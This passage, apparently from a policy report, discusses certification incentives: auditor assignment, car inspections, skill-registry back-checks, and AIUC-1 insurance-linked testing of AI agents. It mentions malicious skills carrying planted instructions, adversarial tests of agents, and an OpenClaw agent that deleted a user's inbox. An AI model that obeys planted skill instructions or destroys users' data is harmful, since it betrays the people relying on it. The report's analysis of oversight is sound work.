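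The reform also held up better than reputation theory would predict. In Klein and Leffler's model, firms cheat in their last period, but the reform was still working in the last season of the two-year experiment, when auditors' reports were compared with the back-checks. The bonus may explain this, since it rewarded accuracy immediately. Auditors may also have hoped that the scheme would continue, or feared losing their certificates.

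Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win auditors business even with back-checks. And random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

### Car inspectors with more competitors

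Car owners can shop for a lenient inspector much as bond issuers shop for a rating. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price set by the state, so they cannot compete on price. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other stations between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, so a garage could lose valuable repair work by failing a car.

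Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, this means about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect is tiny, but its pattern suggests cheating. It did not appear at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. It was also concentrated among cars built before 2001, whose test results were easier to fake. New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Unlike the Gujarat study, this was not an experiment, so other differences between neighbourhoods could explain some of the effect.

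A more recent study from Chile suggests why the New York effect is so small. The Chilean government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area, and about half of the local markets have only one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) analyzes more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a competitor arrived, the chance that a car passed at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many cars for emissions. The increase was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Applying the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, showed almost no effect.

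They also found about 20% more air pollution in places where a competitor had entered. That figure is less certain than the pass rates, which compare the same cars over time. The government mostly added competitors where the number of cars was growing, which could itself worsen the air.

Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single company, chosen by bidding. This agrees with Strausz's argument that a certifier serving the whole market has more to lose from taking a bribe. Their April 2026 paper calls the single-company system the only way to solve the problem, but the working paper version, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, says only that it "proves effective in reducing approval rates". The April paper also offers an alternative closer to the Gujarat reform. The government would assign each driver to a station, and drivers who wanted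 to switch would pay a tax or trade places with another driver.

### Reforms outside the experiment

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL describes this as a scale-up of the tested reforms but gives no figures on back-checks or on whether reports have stayed accurate.

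India then extended the idea to the whole country. The Environment Audit Rules of the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require auditors to be assigned to projects by a random method. However, the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause lists audits assigned by the project's owner among an auditor's duties. It is not clear how that clause fits with random assignment. If owners can still choose their auditors for some audits, those auditors could again have an incentive to please them.

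Random assignment has also worked for audits of town finances. In 2011 Italy stopped letting mayors appoint their towns' auditors and began drawing them at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, finds that towns under the new system ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they became better at raising taxes. The gains were largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture, and larger where auditors had more expertise, so a random draw can lose some of this benefit if it sends an inexperienced auditor to a complicated client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for several years to clients whose affairs take time to learn.

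### What back-checks would cost a skill registry

The big skill registries already resemble part of the Gujarat reform, since authors neither choose nor pay the scanners. But the registries don't regularly back-check scans or reward accuracy. Assigning scanners at random would cost them almost nothing, because software can do it. Paying centrally for automated scans would also be cheap, since each costs well under a dollar.

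Human inspectors are much more expensive. If an independent reviewer needs two hours per skill at $100 an hour, and all 65,175 of ClawHub's June 2026 listings have passed a scan, re-inspecting them all by hand would cost $13 million. The table shows the cost of re-inspecting a random sample and the chance that the sample includes at least one of an auditor's false passes.

| Share of passes re-inspected | Skills | Cost | Chance of a check on 1 false pass | On at least one of 10 | On at least one of 100 |
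|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 652 | $130,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 3,259 | $652,000 | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20%, as in Gujarat | 13,035 | $2.6 million | 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% |

Checking 1% of listings costs $2 per listing, averaged over the whole catalogue. This would probably expose an auditor who habitually skips inspections, but not one who sells a single false pass. The registry would have to repeat the checks as the catalogue changed. ClawHub gained nearly 32,000 listings between March and June 2026, and checking 1% of new listings at that pace would cost about $250,000 a year.

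A back-check is also less informative for skills than for factories. In Gujarat, every reading could be checked against a second one, and many plants were breaking the rules. Malicious skills may be very rare. If one skill in 630 is malicious and an auditor passes everything, a random sample of 652 passed skills has a 35% chance of containing no malicious ones. If the auditor uses a good scanner and only one passed skill in 8,400 is malicious, the chance is about 93%. A clean back-check would therefore be only weak evidence that the auditor had examined the skills.

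The same sample would show much more about ordinary carelessness. In Xiong and Zhang's small test, about 39% of skills raised a definite concern, as did 23% of those that passed the language-model scanner. If these shares held for all of ClawHub, the 652 re-inspected skills would include about 254 with a concern for an auditor that passed everything and about 150 for one that did as well as the scanner, a difference large enough to tell the two apart easily.

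The registry could test whether auditors catch malicious skills by secretly sending each auditor 50 harmless imitations, which it would keep out of the public catalogue. An auditor who passed everything would approve all 50, one who missed 7% would approve three or four, and one who missed 71% would approve about 35. If each imitation took two hours to write, the set would cost $10,000. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical argument for a similar test, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. Attackers might learn to recognise the imitations, as they learn to recognise scanners, so the registry would need to keep writing new ones.

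Registries could reward accurate scanners without paying them, because scanning companies value the exposure. A registry could publish each scanner's error rate, list the most accurate scanner first and drop any that did badly.

Paid audits, which authors commission themselves, would benefit more from random assignment. It would prevent a compliance platform from steering clients to an auditor, as Delve allegedly did. Back-checks would add little to the price. Repeating 1% of the $1,380 AI audits with human sorting described earlier would add about $14 to each bill, and repeating 20% would add $276.

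### Who could require it

The Gujarat reform had a regulator to enforce it. A plant that didn't submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, and in the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once. Even so, roughly 30% of plants submitted no report in a given year. A 2016 Harvard Kennedy School teaching case describes how manufacturers went to court to end the audits, complaining that the regulator never used them. In 2010 the court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to act on them.

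A registry can remove a skill, but the skill's author can move it to another registry or leave it on GitHub. Registries therefore compete for authors much as garages compete for car owners. A strict registry could lose listings to a lenient one, and its operator may care more about growth than about the accuracy of its badges. Back-checks could also embarrass the operator by showing that skills it had approved were bad. Vercel and OpenClaw could introduce back-checks voluntarily, and a reputation for safety might attract cautious users, but no outside body can make either of them continue when the results are bad.

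Companies that make agents are better placed to insist that registries publish back-check results, since their software loads the skills. They could have their agents warn users about skills from registries that don't, which would make moving to a lenient registry less attractive. If the more than 70 platforms that have adopted the format split the $130,000 cost of the check equally, each would pay less than $1,900. The Agentic AI Foundation could collect the money and choose the reviewers, though some of its members run registries or sell agents. Large corporate customers could also demand published results in their contracts. Neither the agent companies nor these customers could stop people who run open-source agents from installing whatever they like.

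## Certification of AI agents tied to insurance

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, whereas registries seldom pay for the harm that an inaccurate scan lets through. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that launched in July 2025, wants to use this incentive to make certificates for AI agents trustworthy. It tests agents, certifies those that meet its own standard, AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for them. A certifier would have a strong reason to test agents properly if it paid for the failures of those it approved, but most of the money behind AIUC's policies seems to come from other insurers.

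### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultant's sales listing, it has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Some of these are documents, such as a plan for what to do when the agent fails, and others concern the agent's behaviour.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an agent that might wrongly pay a refund. The company first shows that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that each transaction has limits, and that the system records every use. A tester then tries to make the agent break these rules. The final report gives the findings, the repairs and the result of a second test.

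Outside experts must repeat such tests at least every three months. They try to manipulate the agent with hostile input, and check whether it produces harmful answers, strays from its job, invents facts or misuses its tools. AIUC runs these tests itself. A separate auditor reviews the company's controls once a year. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC approved.

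The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to get insurance through AIUC-1. It reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category. ElevenLabs does not report how many tests its agents passed, but even an agent that passed all 417 in a category could still fail up to about 0.7% of similar attempts. More than three million of the company's agents are in use, so even a rare failure could happen often.

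### Who does each job

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writes the standard | AIUC |
| Approves the auditors | AIUC |
| Chooses the auditor and the agent to certify | The company seeking the certificate |
| Reviews the company's controls | The auditor |
| Tests the agent every three months | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | AIUC |
| Sells the insurance | AIUC |
| Provides the money for claims | Other insurers, at least in large part |

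In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Zeltser objects to this concentration of roles and compares it to issuer-paid credit ratings. Zeltser also points out that auditors compete for repeat business, and that the standard does not define "AI agent", so a company can decide which of its systems to submit for certification. AIUC has since proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, but a definition would not stop a company from choosing its safest agent.

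According to Schellman, AIUC's staff also help clients find gaps before the audit. Fixing these gaps makes the product safer, but this also means AIUC helps companies prepare for a certificate that it will later decide whether to issue.

Several audit firms now take part. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced its full accreditation on 4 November, and the British standards company BSI also offers the certification (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Certificate holders include the accounting firm KPMG and BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments (Bramwell 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Schellman audited another holder, Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms.

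### The partnership with the AICPA

In October 2026 the AICPA, which sets the standards for SOC 2 reports, formed a partnership with AIUC. Their joint certification combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's guide for accountants, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations describe the certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

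The value of an accountant's signature on the joint product depends on what the signature covers. If the product keeps AIUC-1's division of work, the CPA firm will vouch for the company's controls and AIUC alone will vouch for the tests of the agent's behaviour. A buyer who sees the AICPA's name might reasonably assume that accountants checked both.

The partnership brings in a profession with licences, independence rules and peer review. The AICPA's Carrie Kostelec argued in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that CPAs' credibility and skills suit them to this work. But the AICPA represents the firms that would earn the fees, and the Delve allegations concern reports that licensed firms signed. The same rules may work better for AIUC-1 if reviewers compare several of a firm's reports, as they may now do for SOC 2.

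### The case for insurance

AIUC's founders compare their plan to car insurance, in which safety features such as airbags affect the price (Fortune (2025)). An insurer that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes will want to know how often the agent makes them. It will charge more for a dangerous agent or refuse to cover it, which gives the developer a reason to make the agent safer. The notes to a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman describe the tester as having "skin in the game" (Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*).

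Buyers could also learn from a premium how risky the insurer thinks a product is, which a certificate does not show. Suppose insurers spend 60% of premiums on claims, and a company pays $20,000 a year for $1 million of cover. The insurer expects to pay $12,000 a year in claims, equivalent to a 1.2% chance of a full claim. If a rival with a similar product and the same number of customers pays $60,000 for the same cover, the insurer thinks the rival is three times as risky. A buyer could compare the two prices without reading either audit report.

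Insurers also know more than ordinary customers. A customer usually sees one vendor's report, but an insurer can compare the reports of all its clients and later see which clients make claims. An insurer would be well placed to notice 259 identical sets of test results.

But buyers would have to see the premium, and a certificate shows only that an agent passed. Premiums also depend on how many customers an agent serves, what it can do and how much of each loss its owner must bear. Companies with low premiums could publish them, along with these details. If enough of them did, buyers might wonder whether the companies that kept theirs secret had high premiums.

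### Who pays when an agent fails

According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders answer criticism of their many roles by arguing that losses on certified agents would directly hurt AIUC. The strength of this argument depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, and the company says they are backed by "the world's most trusted insurers" (Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*). A single $50 million claim would be more than three times what AIUC had raised from investors at its launch. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes AIUC as borrowing existing insurers' trust and balance sheets.

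In an invented example, testing an agent carefully costs $30,000 a year more than a cursory test and lowers the yearly chance of a $5 million claim by one percentage point. Careful testing then saves an average of $50,000 a year in claims, so an insurer that paid every claim in full would want it done. A certifier that paid 10% of each claim would save only $5,000 a year and, going by claims alone, would do better to skip the careful test. It would have to pay at least 60% of each claim for the extra testing to cover its cost.

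AIUC still has a lot to lose if it tests carelessly, because insurers that pay too many claims can stop backing its policies. An auditor that gets all its clients from one compliance platform also depends on a single partner, but that partner wants the clients to pass, whereas an insurer wants to know which agents are dangerous. Insurers' influence may therefore be the best part of the scheme, but it works slowly because they will learn of careless testing only after enough agents have caused losses.

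Like AIUC, the Canadian company Armilla AI combines testing with insurance. It assesses AI systems and sells liability cover under authority from insurers in the Lloyd's of London market (Lloyd's' *Armilla AI*). If several companies offered such cover, developers could look for the easiest test. But an insurer that accepted weak tests would attract the worst agents and have to pay for their failures, which sellers of trust seals never had to do.

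The cover may also be narrower than a buyer expects. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that provides incorrect information to a customer, but its announcement omits the insurers, limit, exclusions and price. The policy belongs to the company that makes the agent, so a customer who suffers a loss would normally have to claim against that company first. Buyers should therefore ask to see the policy, particularly whether it covers stolen passwords and attacks through outside tools. Smart contract cover also looked more generous before the theft from Euler, but it paid about 2% of the loss.

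### Whether anyone can price the risk

Insurers set car premiums using records of millions of drivers. AI agents have a much shorter history, and in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li considers the pricing of their risks unsettled. Li gives the example of an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Agents do not always act the same way twice, and they leave few records, so it can be hard to find out afterwards what an agent did and why.

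AIUC-1 could help with the second problem, because it requires companies to keep logs of their agents' actions. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC advises against relying on a model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took. It recommends recording the tools the agent used, the permissions it had and the results. An insurer could use the same records to settle a claim.

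Testing also produces data, but the share of simulated attacks that succeed can differ from the share of customers who will lose money. Only claims experience can show how the two are related. If an insurer covers 100 certified agents for a year and receives three claims, the true yearly rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. A fair premium could therefore be anywhere from a fifth to nearly three times the premium based on the observed 3%.

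Losses may also arrive together because many agents run on the same few AI models. A flaw in one model could lead to claims from dozens of companies in the same week. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board about shared dependencies, and said that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could create false confidence across the market.

Some large insurers seem reluctant to take on such risks. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims arising from AI, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global. If ordinary business policies exclude AI, companies will have more reason to buy separate AI cover, and AIUC may get the clients it needs to collect data. Early premiums will still be partly guesswork, so buyers can't rely on them as precise measures of quality.

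The number of claims paid and certificates withdrawn would be better evidence of AIUC's standards than the number of tests it runs. Researchers could also attack a sample of certified agents and similar uncertified ones without telling AIUC, and compare how often each group failed. Insurers would have at least as much reason as buyers to care if certified agents did no better.

### Who checks the certifier

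AIUC accredits its own auditors, so nobody outside the company has to confirm that they are competent. In older certification schemes, such as the one for ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, a separate accreditation body checks the certifiers. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) sets out what India's accreditation board looks for in a company that wants to issue ISO 42001 certificates. For example, the certifier must take responsibility for its own decisions and have an enforceable contract with each client that covers every certified site.

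Accreditation makes it harder for a careless certifier to enter the market, and the accreditation body can remove one that breaks the rules. But accreditation mostly checks procedures, and a certifier can follow good procedures and still miss serious faults, as the approved payment-card scanners did. ISO 42001 also covers how a company manages AI, not how a particular agent behaves. Buyers therefore have to choose between a scheme with outside oversight and one that tests agents but has much less oversight. Zeltser suggests asking vendors for both certifications.

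The British government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance took a more gradual approach. It favoured building a profession of AI assessors before accrediting firms, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Skilled assessors would help, but a code of ethics would not provide independent repeat tests like the back-checks in Gujarat. AIUC could pay for such tests and let its insurers choose another company to re-examine a random sample of certified agents each year.

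### Skills that arrive after the audit

An AIUC-1 certificate applies to "a specific AI system or product", according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*. The Alliance says companies in this public registry may display the AIUC-1 mark beside their names. A customer could easily mistake the mark for approval of the whole company, or of everything its agent uses.

AIUC-1 contains little about the skills that an agent loads. Companies are expected to restrict agents to approved tools and MCP servers, and the rule on vetting suppliers covers companies that provide AI models. Scanning skills for planted instructions is listed only as an optional safeguard. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that tests of a model alone cannot establish whether a finished system is safe. By the same reasoning, a test of the finished system cannot establish whether a skill added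 afterward is safe.

The three-monthly tests would catch only some of these changes. The copied Paperclip skills were malicious for about three weeks before their removal, so an agent that installed one then would have had roughly a one in four chance of a scheduled test during those weeks. The tester would also have had to give the agent a task that made it open the infected setup guide.

This gap matters less for an agent that answers customers' calls with a fixed set of tools, and many of the early certificate holders sell products for one kind of business task. The certificate would go out of date almost immediately for an agent like OpenClaw, whose users add skills whenever they like. A buyer could still learn from it that the agent limits the damage a bad skill can do, for example by keeping passwords out of reach and asking for approval before sending money.

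Certifying every skill separately would cost far too much. If an author spent 100 hours preparing, at $100 an hour, the work would cost $10,000 before fees. A company can spread that cost over many customers, but most skill authors charge nothing. Many requirements, such as quarterly reviews of internal processes, also make little sense for one person who has written a page of instructions.

Platforms could do some of this work for the authors who use them. ElevenLabs estimates that agents built on its platform start up to 75% of the way to certification because the platform already has many of the safeguards, and one customer finished in four weeks. A skill registry could likewise seek certification for its own scanning, its handling of updates and the sealed environment in which it runs new skills. Its authors would pay nothing, and an insurer could base the premium on how many malicious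 skills the registry had let through.
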